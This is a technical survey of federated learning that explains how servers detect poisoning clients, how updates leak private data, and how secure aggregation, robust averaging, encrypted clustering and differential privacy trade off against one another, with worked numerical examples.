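Fenoglio and colleagues used synthetic data with two features, medical records on breast cancer and diabetes, and 10,000 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10. To make the clients' data non-IID, they divided each class into clusters of similar examples and gave each client one cluster from each of two classes. The basic set-up for plotting attacks had five honest clients and one attacker, which used one of four methods:

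- Label flipping: the attacker trains on wrong labels.
- Inverted loss: it trains its model to make the loss as high as possible.
- Crafted noise: it returns the previous global model with random noise added.
- Inverted gradient: it reverses the latest change in the global model.

In the synthetic data, each client held one slice of the input range. The researchers split one of the two largest clients into three and the other into two, making eight honest clients. On the counterfactual plane, the three clients from one slice formed a cluster, as did the two from the other. Clients with neighbouring slices also tended to be next to each other. The error plane didn't show these groups because all the honest clients moved in the same direction, but the attacker was clearly separate from them.

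The counterfactuals thus reflected similarities in data that the server had never seen. The test was easy, though, because the clients in each cluster had data from the same slice. On the breast cancer data and the digits, the plane showed only two main groups, the honest clients and the attacker, even though the honest clients' data differed.

The paths also gave some indication of how a client was attacking. A client that added noise wandered randomly around the global model, while one that inverted the gradient moved opposite to the global model in every round. The researchers interpreted individual plots knowing which attack they had used. Someone monitoring a real system would have to recognise the pattern without that knowledge.

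### Accuracy under attack

Fenoglio and colleagues tested the weighting method on four datasets. The table shows mean accuracy in percent over five conditions (the four attacks and no attack). "Best alternative" is the most accurate of four standard defences that combine parameters without a probe set. The last column shows the accuracy of plain averaging with no attack.

| Dataset | Best alternative | Error score only | Counterfactual score only | Both scores | Plain averaging, no attack |
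|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 93.5 | 95.0 | 95.3 | 95.8 | 96.6 |
| Diabetes | 70.6 | 71.4 | 72.2 | 72.4 | 73.5 |
| MNIST, 10,000 images | 71.9 | 74.3 | 80.1 | 77.4 | 79.6 |
| CIFAR-10, 10,000 images | 94.7 | 95.5 | 96.5 | 96.3 | 97.5 |

The full method beat the best alternative on all four datasets, by 1.6 to 5.5 percentage points. The paper highlights larger gains on the digits over the median, which takes the middle value of each parameter across clients. It reports gains of up to 10 points under label flipping and up to 16 without an attack. The detailed results support the first figure, with accuracies of 74.6% for the full method and 64.2% for the median. Without an attack, however, the full method scored 81.0% and the median 68.8%, a gain of about 12 points. Using counterfactuals alone gave a gain of about 15 points over the median.

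Without an attack, most of the new weights' gain over the median arises because the median performs worse than plain averaging. Plain averaging reached 79.6%, almost 11 points more than the median, and the new weights added little more than a point to that.

Trimmed mean, which discards the most extreme values of each parameter before averaging, did better than the full method against inverted gradients on three of the four datasets. Its lead was 0.2 points or less on the breast cancer data and CIFAR-10, and larger on the digits, where it scored 77.7% against 74.6%. The standard errors on the digits were 2.0 and 0.6 points, so even this gap could be chance, but the attack exploits a weakness in the scores. As training converges, the global model changes less, so a client that reverses the latest change returns almost the same model as before. On CIFAR-10, the method gave such an attacker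 more weight as training went on. Each false update is small by that stage, but it still works against the remaining progress.

The error score may misclassify honest clients with unusual data as attackers, because their models can do consistently badly on the server's examples. Fenoglio and colleagues conclude, contrary to some earlier work, that predictive performance alone doesn't reliably identify hostile clients when data are non-IID. Adding the error score to the counterfactual score reduced mean accuracy on both image datasets, though it helped slightly on the medical data.

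A preliminary test on CIFAR-10 left one honest client's kind of data out of the probe set. The client's combined score still overlapped with those of the other honest clients and was clearly above the attacker's. This suggests that counterfactuals can partly compensate for an unrepresentative probe set. But the attacker in this test added noise to its model, and none of the attacks in the main comparison adapted to the scoring method. The main comparison also didn't include defences that cluster clients, such as FLAME.

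### What the planes require

The server needs a clean, labelled dataset that resembles the clients' data. A hospital consortium might be able to assemble one, but assembling one for private phone messages would be harder. The dataset can be small. In a test on the diabetes data, 250 examples worked about as well as larger sets, and the breast cancer experiments used only 89. Fenoglio and colleagues suggest that generated examples could replace real ones. The server also has to run each client's model separately, so it can't use secure aggregation to hide individual models.

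Clients have to train and upload the generator as well as the main model. For the digits, the main network had 12.42 million parameters, and the generator added between 1.8% and 7.6%, depending on its size. The smallest version was at least as accurate as the largest. The server compares every pair of clients, so the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of clients. With 200 clients there are 19,900 pairs, and comparing them took about a minute per round more than plain averaging.

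Fenoglio and colleagues expect large systems to rely on the scores, because no one could follow the paths of 200 clients by eye. The counterfactual plane can mislead even with a few clients. The researchers chose t-SNE to preserve the distances between clients and clusters, but Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025) proved in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* that t-SNE plots don't reliably show how far apart clusters are.

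A t-SNE plot of clients can mislead, partly because adding the same amount to every squared distance doesn't change the plot. Suppose clients are 1 apart within groups and 3 apart between groups, so the squared distances are 1 and 9. Adding 100 to both squared distances makes the distances 10.05 and 10.44. The groups have almost disappeared, but t-SNE can produce the same plot. Bergam and colleagues also proved that t-SNE can't show one point as extremely far from all the others, and they found that distant outliers often ended up inside clusters. An attacker could therefore look like an ordinary client in the plot. The weights avoid this problem because the server computes the counterfactual score from the original distances.

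### Changes in activation regions

*Detecting Atypical Clients in Federated Learning via Representation-Level Divergence* (Pérez-Corral, Mestre and colleagues, May 2026) measures how local training changes the way a network groups its inputs. The method needs neither a generator nor labelled examples. It uses networks of rectified linear units, which pass on positive values and output zero otherwise. Each unit is therefore either on or off for a given input, and inputs that produce the same on-or-off pattern in a layer belong to the same activation region.

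For two inputs $i$ and $j$, the server counts the units in layer $l$ that are on for one input and off for the other. If this number is $H_l(i,j)$ and the layer has $n_l$ units, the affinity of the two inputs is

$$K_l(i,j) = 1 - \frac{H_l(i,j)}{n_l}$$

The server calculates the affinity of every pair of probe inputs, first for the global model and then for the client's model after local training. The difference between the two tables is

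$$d_l = \sqrt{\sum_{i,j} \big(K_l^{\text{global}}(i,j) - K_l^{\text{client}}(i,j)\big)^2}$$

For example, suppose a layer has four units and the probe set has three inputs:

| Input | Pattern in the global model | Pattern in the client's model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1100 | 1100 |
| 2 | 1110 | 1100 |
| 3 | 0011 | 0011 |

Local training has moved input 2 into the same region as input 1. Their affinity rises from 0.75 to 1, and the affinity of inputs 2 and 3 falls from 0.25 to 0. Each pair appears twice in the table, so $d_l = \sqrt{4 \times 0.25^2} = 0.5$. Reordering the units wouldn't change $d_l$, because any two inputs would still have the same number of units in common.

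The final measure adds up the layers but gives less weight to later ones if earlier ones have already changed:

$$D = d_1 + e^{-\beta d_1} d_2 + e^{-\beta (d_1 + d_2)} d_3 + \dots$$

The reasoning is that a difference in a later layer means little if the inputs have already taken different routes through earlier layers. With $\beta = 1$, $d_1 = 0.5$ and $d_2 = 1$, the second layer contributes about 0.61. If $d_1$ were 3, the second layer would contribute only about 0.05.

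This discount may be too strong in practice. Pérez-Corral and colleagues set $\beta$ to 1 and used 128 probe inputs, so each table had more than 16,000 entries. If the affinities in the first layer typically changed by 0.05, $d_1$ would be about 6.4. The discount would then reduce the second layer's difference to less than 0.2% of its value, and the measure would depend almost entirely on the first layer.

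### Spotting a client with corrupted data

In the first experiment, a small network learned to recognise pictures of clothing. When clients had similar mixtures of classes, the measure settled at similar values across clients. When the mixtures were very uneven, the values were higher and some clients' values stayed far from the rest, although nobody had tampered with their data.

The second experiment had ten clients with moderately uneven data. Pérez-Corral and colleagues corrupted the images on one client with changes such as noise, rotation or blurring, then compared each client's divergence $D_c$ with the median:

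$$z_c = \frac{D_c - \text{median}}{\text{MAD} + \varepsilon}$$

MAD, the median absolute deviation, is the typical distance from the median, and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If five clients have divergences of 1.8, 1.9, 2.0, 2.2 and 4.0, the median is 2.0 and the MAD is 0.2. The last client's score is 10, while the others range from −1 to 1.

The corrupted client consistently scored much higher than the others, both on the clothing pictures and with a larger network on CIFAR-10, so the measure seems able to detect this kind of faulty data without labels. But Pérez-Corral and colleagues didn't give a cut-off for raising an alarm or a false alarm rate. They also didn't test a corrupted client among clients with very uneven data. Their first experiment suggests that honest clients could stand out too in that setting.

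They left deliberate attacks to future work, and label flipping may be particularly difficult to detect. A client could make the model classify 1s as 7s by changing mainly the final layer (where Auror found signs of such attacks), leaving the activation regions of earlier layers almost intact.

The measure gives each client a single number, which is enough to rank clients but not to group them, because two clients could be equally far from the global model in different ways. The same formula could compare clients with each other, and the server could cluster the results, but the experiments compared clients only with the global model.

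### Earlier visual tools

Earlier tools for monitoring federated training usually started from parameters. *VADAF* (Meng, Wei and colleagues, 2021) combines automatic warnings with interactive charts. It measures the distance between each client's parameters and the new global model, then flags any client whose distance exceeds the median by more than three times a rescaled MAD. If the five divergences above were parameter distances, the limit would be about 2.5, and VADAF would flag only the last client.

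VADAF shows the clients in a round as points around the global model. When a client's parameters trigger a warning, the user can examine that client's results on test data to help explain it. The system also groups clients by how many rounds they have joined, because newcomers can look abnormal just from lack of training. Meng and colleagues demonstrated VADAF on simulations, including one in which 100 of 3,383 clients trained on handwritten digits in each round. For a larger image network, they stored only the final layer.

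Other tools are designed to show whether a client is helping the model. *Inspecting the Running Process of Horizontal Federated Learning via Visual Analytics* describes one that combines anomaly detection with estimates of each client's contribution. *FedCare*, by Tianye Zhang and colleagues, goes further by assessing whether a failure is malicious and recommending a defence. These tools leave much of the judgement to the user, which can be an advantage in a small consortium where someone knows the members.

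### Grouping clients by explanations

A server could also group clients by how much their models rely on each input feature. For example, hospitals could report how much their models rely on blood pressure, heart rate and age, and the server could cluster those with similar lists. The reason for the grouping would be easier to understand than a similarity between millions of parameters. *FedNAMs* (2025) reports such a difference between clients, with resting blood pressure a significant predictor of heart disease for some but not for others.

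Recent work is close to this idea but mostly uses explanations for other purposes. Zuziak and colleagues mention SPATL-XLC, a 2025 method that uses explanations to guide client selection in clustered federated learning. *FedMTFI* (2026) combines cluster-based aggregation with weights from SHAP, a technique that divides a prediction into contributions from each input feature. In *XAI FL-IDS* (2026), a system for detecting network intrusions, clients save SHAP values with their identity and the round number, which makes it possible to track how feature importance changes over time and between clients.

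SHAP values from different clients are hard to compare if each client calculates them on its own data. In a linear model, blood pressure's contribution is its coefficient multiplied by the difference between the patient's blood pressure and the average. If all patients at one hospital have similar blood pressure, the contributions there will be small, even if the same model gives large ones at another hospital. Clusters could then reflect differences in patients rather than in models. Running all the models on the same probe set, as the counterfactual plane does, would avoid this.

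Zuziak and colleagues studied the opposite relationship, whether clustering improves explanations. They clustered clients by their updates, then used Grad-CAM to highlight the parts of an image that most influenced each cluster's model. With their better clustering methods, the highlights tended to focus more on the object and less on irrelevant areas. They also measured how quickly a model's confidence fell when they removed the highlighted pixels and rose when they added them. They concluded that good clusters produce more meaningful explanations. Some of the improvement may come from more accurate models, since these tests depend on the model's confidence in its answer.

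In *Explainable Federated Learning via Global-Local Attribution Alignment* (2026), clients share short summaries of their explanations and train to bring them closer to a common profile. This could make the global model's explanations more consistent, but it would also reduce the differences a server would need to form clusters.

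## The case for not inspecting individual clients

Almost all the methods described so far require the server to examine what each client sends, but there is a case for building systems that prevent this. Individual updates leak private data, cryptography can hide them without changing their average, and a server can limit the damage from bad clients without knowing who they are.

### What an update gives away

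In the simplest models, an update can reveal the training data exactly. Suppose a clinic trains the model $\hat{y} = w \cdot x + b$ on a single patient with blood pressure readings $x = (120, 80)$. With squared loss, the gradient is $e\,x$ for the weights and $e$ for the constant $b$, where $e$ is the prediction error. If $e$ is 0.5, the server receives (60, 40) and 0.5, and dividing the first by the second gives (120, 80). A learning rate would multiply both parts and cancel out. This method fails when the batch contains more than one patient. If the batch also includes a patient with readings of (140, 90) and an error of −0.3, the same division gives (90, 65), which matches neither patient.

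For deeper networks, an attacker can search for the data instead. In a gradient inversion attack, the server guesses an input $x$, computes the gradient it would produce, and adjusts the guess to bring this closer to the gradient $g$ that the client sent:

$$\min_x \; d\big(\nabla \ell(w; x, y),\, g\big)$$

Here $d$ is a measure of distance, such as cosine distance. Early demonstrations recovered recognisable photographs. *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (Valadi, Beerens and colleagues, 2025) found that this is unlikely with modern image models trained in the usual way, even when the client trained on one image at a time and the attacker knew the correct label. The finding doesn't cover text or medical tables, attackers with a good model of what the data look like, or servers that tamper with the model to make it leak more. Other kinds of attack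 are still improving. *SPEAR++* (2025) presents one that scales better than its predecessor, and says that the conditions under which such attacks are a realistic threat are poorly understood.

The uncertainty already has practical consequences. Valadi and colleagues describe a Swedish pilot in which two healthcare providers trained a model to predict readmission after heart failure. The national privacy authority concluded that the clients' model weights might contain sensitive information that an attacker could extract, and the project did not continue. The authority has since softened its stance.

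Clusters can reveal private information about clients without anyone reconstructing a photograph, so the difficulty of reconstruction is little reassurance. If a health app's clients fall into clusters by illness, and one member is known to have diabetes, the others probably have it too. *Fed-BRDECS* (2026) raises a similar concern about clustering data points across clients, where the number of points a client has in each cluster could reveal its mix of disease types or manufacturing defects. *On the privacy of federated Clustering* (2023) lists cluster centres, assignments and sizes as possible leaks.

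### How secure aggregation hides updates

The server needs only the sum of the updates to train a model. Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data*, designed a protocol that reveals the sum and nothing else. Each pair of clients agrees on a secret random number, which one of them adds to its input and the other subtracts. Suppose three clients hold the inputs 5, 7 and 9. A and B agree on 3, A and C on 2, and B and C on 4:

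| Client | Input | Masks | Sent to the server |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | +3 − 2 | 6 |
| B | 7 | −3 + 4 | 8 |
| C | 9 | +2 − 4 | 7 |
| Total | 21 | 0 | 21 |

The server adds up 6, 8 and 7 and gets the correct total of 21. With masks this small, a 6 would still suggest an input somewhere near 6. The real protocol therefore rounds updates to whole numbers and works modulo a large number $R$, so that totals wrap around like hours on a clock. Client $u$ sends

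$$y_u = x_u + \sum_v p_{u,v} \pmod R, \qquad p_{u,v} = -p_{v,u}$$

Because the masks are uniformly random between 0 and $R-1$, so is each masked value.

Phones often drop out partway through a round, which leaves masks that don't cancel. If C never replies, the server has 6 + 8 = 14 instead of 12. To allow for this, clients give each other encrypted shares of their secrets, and enough clients together can reconstruct C's masks and remove the surplus of 2. But a server could then falsely claim that C had dropped out, obtain C's masks and recover C's true value, 9, from the 7 that C sent. Each client therefore adds a second mask of its own. The other clients will help remove either a client's pairwise masks or its second mask, but never both.

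The protocol tolerates the loss of up to a third of the clients. With 1,024 clients and about a million 16-bit values each, every client sends 1.73 times as much data as it would without masks.

Secure aggregation therefore rules out clustering by updates. The server can't tell from the masked values 6, 8 and 7 which inputs are alike. Masking also hides attacks. If A sent 500 instead of 5, the total would be 516, and the server couldn't tell which client was responsible. In *Differential Secrecy for Distributed Data*, Talwar points out that under standard protocols a client can have a large influence on the sum without being detected, and proposes a more robust protocol that uses several servers.

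### Limiting harm without naming suspects

A server that does see individual updates can still avoid judging the clients by replacing the average with a rule that a few extreme values can't move far. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, showed that if the server uses any fixed weighted average, one hostile client that knows the other updates can produce whatever result it wants. For example, if four honest clients send 1, 1.1, 0.9 and 1.0, a fifth can make the average −5 by sending −29.

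Now suppose that the fifth client sends 10. The mean is 14/5 = 2.8, almost three times what any honest client sent. The median is 1.0. For updates with many parameters, the server takes the median of each parameter separately:

$$\text{median}(\Delta)_j = \text{median}\big(\Delta_{1,j}, \dots, \Delta_{K,j}\big)$$

where $K$ is the number of clients. As long as most clients are honest, the result for each parameter lies between the lowest and highest honest values.

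The trimmed mean sorts the values, drops the $b$ lowest and the $b$ highest, and averages the rest:

$$\text{trimmed mean}_j = \frac{1}{K-2b} \sum_{i=b+1}^{K-b} \Delta_{(i),j}$$

Here $\Delta_{(i),j}$ is the $i$-th smallest value of parameter $j$. With $b = 1$, the server drops 0.9 and 10, and the mean of the other three values is about 1.03.

Krum, the rule that Blanchard and colleagues proposed, selects one client's whole update. If up to $h$ clients may be hostile, the server scores each update by its squared distances to its $K-h-2$ closest neighbours, a set written $N_i$, and uses the update with the lowest score:

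$$s(i) = \sum_{j \in N_i} \lVert \Delta_i - \Delta_j \rVert^2$$

In the example, $K = 5$ and $h = 1$, so Krum scores each update against its two nearest neighbours. The two updates of 1 score 0.01, those of 0.9 and 1.1 score 0.02, and the update of 10 scores about 160. Krum picks an update with the lowest score, which here is 1.

The score must include only close neighbours. Suppose five honest clients send 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, while one attacker sends 100 and another sends 17.5. The mean of all seven values is 17.5, and the mean always has the lowest total squared distance to all the values, so a rule that picked the update with the lowest total would choose the second attacker. Krum, which considers three neighbours here, gives 17.5 a score above 800 and a value of 1.0 a score of 0.01.

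Blanchard and colleagues proved that training with Krum converges if $2h + 2 < K$ and the honest gradients aren't too noisy. They also assumed that all honest clients draw their data from the same distribution, which is seldom true in federated learning. In the earlier example of 15 clients whose best model is at $w = 0$ and 5 whose best is at $w = 4$, the median gradient always comes from the majority, so training settles at $w = 0$, as it would if the server had excluded the minority. A trimmed mean that drops five values from each end and Krum with $h = 5$ both give the same result. With all three rules, the final model takes no account of the five clients, even though none of them has been labelled malicious.

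*Fixing by Mixing* (2023) bounds the error of a slightly different version of Krum, which works with any honest majority. With $K$ clients and up to $h$ attackers, the squared distance between its result and the honest average is at most $6\left(1 + \frac{h}{K-2h}\right)$ times the variance of the honest updates. For 20 clients and up to 5 attackers, the factor is 9. The bound therefore allows a large error when the honest clients' updates differ widely.

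Robust averaging doesn't solve the privacy problem either. The median and trimmed mean need every client's value for each parameter, and Krum needs the distance between every pair of updates. The ordinary mean is the only rule above that the server can compute from a secure sum. A compromise is to sum small groups of clients securely, then take the median of the group averages. With 100 clients in ten groups, three attackers can corrupt at most three groups. The server still sees ten averages, and each one hides a client's update among only nine others.

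### A secret permutation, and what one colluder does to it

Supporters of clustering have replied with ways to group clients that reveal less. Sattler and colleagues' splitting method needs only the lengths of updates and the angles between them, neither of which depends on the order of the parameters. They therefore suggest that clients use a shared random seed to shuffle their updates in the same way before sending them. The server clusters and averages the shuffled updates, and the clients reverse the shuffle when they receive the average.

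For example, suppose A's update is (3, 4, 0) and B's is (4, 3, 0). Their cosine similarity is 0.96. If the permutation moves the last parameter to the front, the server receives (0, 3, 4) and (0, 4, 3), and the similarity is still 0.96.

But if B gives the server the seed, the server can reverse the shuffle for A and every other client. One such leak is enough, and a server that can register a phone of its own can get the seed without anyone's help. Even if the seed stays secret, shuffling hides positions but not values. In a text model with one input per word, the number of nonzero entries would still reveal how many different words someone had typed.

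Secure aggregation handles the same situation much better. In the example with 5, 7 and 9, if C reveals its masks, the server can remove them from the other two messages, leaving 8 from A and 4 from B. The mask of 3 that A and B share still hides both inputs, so the server learns only their sum, 12. *Federated Learning with Autotuned Communication-Efficient Secure Aggregation* (2019) describes a version that remains secure when an attacker controls up to a third of the devices and can see everything on the server.

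Another reply is to let clients choose their own cluster, as IFCA does, so that the server sees at most which cluster each client chose. With four clusters, that choice contains at most two bits of information, while an update contains millions of numbers. The choice can still reveal a client's diagnosis if the clusters happen to correspond to diagnoses.

### Clustering encrypted summaries

IFCA's main drawback is that clients have to download every model. *Encryption-Compatible Clustered Federated Learning via Distributed Expectation-Maximization over Metadata* (Ben Ali, Péninou and colleagues, July 2026) introduced FLAMECHE, which replaces the models with short summaries of the clients' data, called metadata. Earlier methods of this kind, such as PACFL, generally send the summaries to the server unencrypted. Clustering encrypted summaries would be slow, because practical encryption schemes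 handle addition well but most other operations badly.

FLAMECHE therefore leaves the server with nothing to do but add. It is based on expectation-maximisation, a standard procedure that alternates between two steps. The expectation step estimates how likely each client is to belong to each cluster, given the clusters' current parameters. The maximisation step re-estimates those parameters from the clients, weighted by these probabilities. In general, client $i$ belongs to cluster $k$ with probability

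$$\gamma_{i,k} = \frac{\pi_k\, P(\phi_i \mid \theta_k)}{\sum_l \pi_l\, P(\phi_i \mid \theta_l)}$$

where $\phi_i$ is the client's metadata, $\theta_k$ describes cluster $k$ and $\pi_k$ is the cluster's share of all clients. The version that Ben Ali and colleagues tested is simpler and resembles k-means, with each client belonging entirely to its closest cluster:

1. All clients use a shared seed to create the same random, untrained network. Each client passes its examples through the network and averages the outputs for each class. These averages are its metadata, which it encrypts and uploads once.
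2. In each round, the server sends the cluster centres to the participating clients. Each client picks the centre closest to its metadata by cosine distance.
3. The client downloads and trains only that cluster's model. It returns the result with its cluster number and its distance from the centre.
4. The server adds up the encrypted metadata in each cluster. Dividing by the number of members gives the new centre. If the server can't decrypt the sum, the clients do this step themselves.
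5. Every ten rounds, the server checks for empty clusters. If there are any, it refills them with clients from the cluster whose members are furthest from their centre on average.

Averaging each class separately lets the method detect conflicting labels. If a client labels 1s as 7s, its average for class 7 is computed from pictures of 1s. An untrained network works because it tends to map similar inputs to similar outputs. Plain average images separated the groups about as well on four of the five datasets, but they are easier to interpret and so reveal more about a client's data.

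The tests used 100 clients in four equal groups, and 20 clients took part in each of the 100 rounds. Depending on the setting, the groups differed in their labels, in the appearance of their images, or in image orientation (or a similar transformation) combined with uneven classes. The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over these three settings. FedGroup clusters updates, K-Fed clusters average images, and the last row shows the accuracy when the true groups are known. TissueMNIST and PathMNIST contain medical images.

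| Method | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | TissueMNIST | PathMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federated averaging | 81.9 | 66.9 | 54.4 | 21.6 | 31.0 |
| FedGroup | 89.5 | 78.3 | 56.8 | 29.6 | 44.6 |
| IFCA | 93.0 | 78.6 | 51.2 | 30.3 | 33.2 |
| K-Fed | 89.4 | 73.2 | 48.1 | 30.8 | 46.2 |
| PACFL | 80.8 | 66.8 | 40.1 | 23.3 | 34.5 |
| FLAMECHE | 94.8 | 82.6 | 64.7 | 32.7 | 45.5 |
| True groups known | 96.3 | 83.7 | 66.1 | 32.1 | 49.1 |

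FLAMECHE was the most accurate method on four datasets and came close to the accuracy reached when the groups were known. It was given the correct number of clusters, as were the other methods that need it, and the groups were as clearly separated as in most such tests.

Encryption is practical because the metadata are small. For ResNet-18, a common image network, the metadata consist of 5,120 numbers and the model of about 11 million. Masking the metadata for secure aggregation took 2.5 milliseconds, compared with 5.4 seconds for the whole model. CKKS, an encryption scheme that allows approximate addition of encrypted numbers, took 9 milliseconds for the metadata and 10.3 seconds for the model. Paillier, an older scheme that adds whole numbers exactly, took 58 seconds to encrypt the metadata alone. The approximation in CKKS barely affected the clusters on four datasets, but on TissueMNIST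 it reduced agreement with the true groups from 1.00 to 0.85, on a scale where 1 is perfect and random groups score about 0.

The protection is incomplete. In the basic version, the server still sees each client's cluster number and distance from the centre. If all clients hold the same decryption key, one client colluding with the server can expose every client's metadata, just as with the secret permutation. Secure aggregation avoids a shared key, but its masks cancel only within a round, so the server can't keep adding metadata from earlier rounds. Ben Ali and colleagues suggest using only metadata from the current round's participants, and this made little difference in an example run.

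In that variant, a client is sometimes the only participant from its cluster in a round, so the cluster's "sum" is just that client's metadata. With four clusters of 25 clients each and 20 participants per round, this happens to a given cluster in about 1.3% of rounds, or about five times across all four clusters over 100 rounds. Requiring a minimum number of participants in each sum would prevent it.

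FLAMECHE also only helps train separate models. A hostile client can send false metadata or join any cluster, and the server is even less likely to notice than before.

### Noise that hides clients also hides clusters

Even a perfectly hidden sum can reveal something about one client, especially if the server knows most of the others. Differential privacy limits this by adding random noise. A training procedure $M$ is differentially private at the level of clients if, for any two sets of clients $D$ and $D'$ that differ by one client, and any set of possible results $S$,

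$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

Small values of $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ mean that the result would be almost equally likely with or without any particular client. To achieve this, the system clips each update to a maximum length, which limits each client's contribution, and then adds noise in proportion to that maximum.

The effect of the noise on clustering depends on where it is added. Suppose each update has a million parameters and a length of 1, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1 for each parameter. Adding the noise once to the sum of 6,500 updates shifts their average by about 0.15. Adding it to each update separately makes clustering by direction hopeless, because the dot product of two identical updates is 1 and the noise changes it by a random amount of around 1,000.

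*Differentially Private Clustered Federated Learning* (2024) proposes a way to cluster clients despite the noise in their updates. In the first round, clients train on their full datasets at once, which leaves less noise in their updates than training on small batches. The server uses these updates to estimate how likely each client is to belong to each cluster. In later rounds, clients switch to small batches and choose models by their losses, as in IFCA.

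Noise also affects small clusters' models more, because they have fewer updates to dilute it. For the same privacy protection, the average of 10 updates needs ten times as much noise as the average of 100. *Differentially Private Federated Clustering with Random Rebalancing* (2025) sets a minimum number of updates per cluster and fills small clusters with random updates from large ones. If the minimum is 50, a cluster with 10 updates receives 40 from larger clusters. This cuts the noise to a fifth, but four-fifths of the updates now come from clients that belong in other clusters. It is therefore hardest to provide private models for small, unusual groups, which most need their own.

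*Fed-BRDECS* warns that cluster sizes may still reveal the makeup of a client's data after noise is added, unless there is so much noise that the sizes are hardly useful.

### What production systems show the server

Google's older keyboard system received model updates from phones. Daly, Xiao and colleagues explain that the server could directly access these updates, so Google used secure aggregation and noise to limit what the server could learn from them. With considerable effort, phone owners could check the software on their own device, but they could not verify what the server was doing.

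In the newer system, which trains models in protected hardware, only approved programs can decrypt the examples that phones upload. Before uploading, each phone checks that the list of approved programs is in a public log. The people running the training can see which encrypted uploads go into each round but not their contents, and the models they receive already have noise added.

This arrangement also needs less noise for the same privacy guarantee. Because all the data arrive before training starts, the program can schedule each phone's contributions evenly. For an English model trained for 5,000 rounds, it needed a little over half as much noise as the older system. In a live test with 3.5 million devices in each group, the best new model needed a privacy budget a third as large as the production model's, with no loss in typing speed.

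But the guarantee depends on the hardware. Bell-Clark, Cheu and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening Confidential Federated Compute against Side-channel Attacks*, identified side channels (indirect signals, such as patterns of memory use) in Google's platform that an insider could exploit to bypass the privacy guarantee. Gascón and Raykova (2026), in *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation*, expect researchers to keep finding more.

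The new protocol runs secure aggregation inside the protected hardware, so individual data are never decrypted, even there. Google had deployed two earlier generations of secure aggregation at scale, but their use was limited because phones had to stay online for several rounds of messages. The new protocol needs one message per phone. Its first announced use is to measure how well Android's on-device safety features work, rather than to train models.

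Other phone systems follow similar principles. Daly, Xiao and colleagues report that Meta's system also combines updates in protected hardware. *Private Federated Learning In Real World Application*, by Ji, Bandyopadhyay and colleagues, describes an Apple system that sends only model updates to a server, which aggregates them with privacy guarantees. Systems for groups of hospitals or banks vary more. In the Swedish pilot, the regulator was concerned that someone could analyse a single participant's weights.

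An engineer at Google therefore can't take the keyboard's updates and cluster them. But the newer system can run any approved Python program, which could in principle cluster clients inside the hardware, take a median or clip a hostile update. The program would have to be public and could release only anonymised results. Engineers might then learn that the model works badly for about 8% of phones, but not which phones. The noise would probably hide a group of a few dozen phones among millions.

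## Do clusters reflect real differences in the clients' data?

Many clustering methods are based on the assumption that each client's data come from one of a few distributions, and that a good cluster contains the clients that share one. If this holds, engineers could use clusters to learn about data they can't see, such as which hospitals have similar patients. But a server forms clusters from updates, losses or data summaries, and each of these reflects only some of the differences in the data.

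### Different data and incompatible data

Suppose five clients hold pictures of 1s and 7s, and each picture has a single feature. Client A has equal numbers of both digits. Each of the others differs from A in one of the four ways data can be non-IID.

| Client | What differs from A | Feature if labelled 1 | Feature if labelled 7 | Overall mean | Overall variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Nothing | 0 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
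| B | Features: all values are 1 higher | 1 | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| C | Labels: three-quarters are 1s | 0 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| D | Labels given features: the labels are swapped | 4 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| E | Features given labels: 7s look different | 0 | 6 | 3 | 9 |

A model that predicts "7" whenever the feature is above 2.5 makes no mistakes on A, B, C or E, but gets all of D's pictures wrong. All five datasets are different, but only D needs its own model. Two clusters are therefore enough for training, though five would describe the data more fully. The 2019 test kept a client with the digits 0 to 4 in the same cluster as a client with 5 to 9, which was right for training even though the two had no digits in common.

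Jothimurugesan, Hsieh and colleagues (2022), in *Federated Learning under Distributed Concept Drift*, make a similar distinction between differences like B's, for which one model can be enough, and differences like D's, which often call for separate models. Differences like E's may or may not need separate models. If E's 7s had a feature of 1, they would look exactly like B's 1s, and no single model could suit both clients.

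Fenoglio, Barbiero and colleagues (2025), in *FLUX*, measured how accurate one global model is under each kind of difference. They gave ten clients handwritten digits and increased the differences in eight steps. At the highest level, federated averaging reached 86.8% accuracy when each client held only three digits, 79.9% when the same digit had different rotations on different clients, and 71.4% when whole datasets differed in rotation and colour. When each client shuffled the labels of eight digits, accuracy fell to 39.4%. The clients trained a small network for only ten rounds. Longer training or a larger network might improve the first three results, but neither would resolve the conflict between the clients' shuffled labels.

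### Which signals register which differences

The table below shows which signals would separate each client from A, assuming the server measures updates and losses on the model with the threshold of 2.5.

| Client | Update or loss | Label counts | Overall mean and variance | Mean for each label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B (features) | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| C (labels) | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| D (labels given features) | Yes | No | No | Yes |
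| E (features given labels) | No | No | Yes | Yes |

Earlier in training, updates can reflect all four differences. For example, while the model still makes mistakes, C's update pushes it further towards answering "1" than A's does. The same method can therefore group the same clients differently depending on when it runs. Clusters from the first few rounds may reflect which labels clients hold, while clusters from a settled model are more likely to reflect conflicts.

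Losses contain less information than updates, because two clients with the same loss can make different mistakes. If the server sends clients several models to choose from, as in IFCA, their choices distinguish them only once the models differ enough.

Summaries of clients' data can differ in ways that don't matter to the model. Li, Avdiukhin and colleagues (2024), in *FIELDING*, point out that label counts and average features also can't reveal a change in how inputs relate to labels. Gradients can, but they take more computation, contain training noise and change as the model changes.

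### How FLUX describes a client's data

FLUX combines the last two columns of the table, so its summary would separate all five clients. It works as follows:

1. The clients train a global model until its accuracy has almost stopped improving. Clustering starts no earlier than the third round.
2. Each client runs its examples through the model and takes the outputs of the last hidden layer. A shared random seed lets all clients reduce these outputs to ten numbers per example in the same way.
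3. The client computes the mean and variance of each of the ten numbers, first over all its examples and then separately for each class. These figures are its descriptor.
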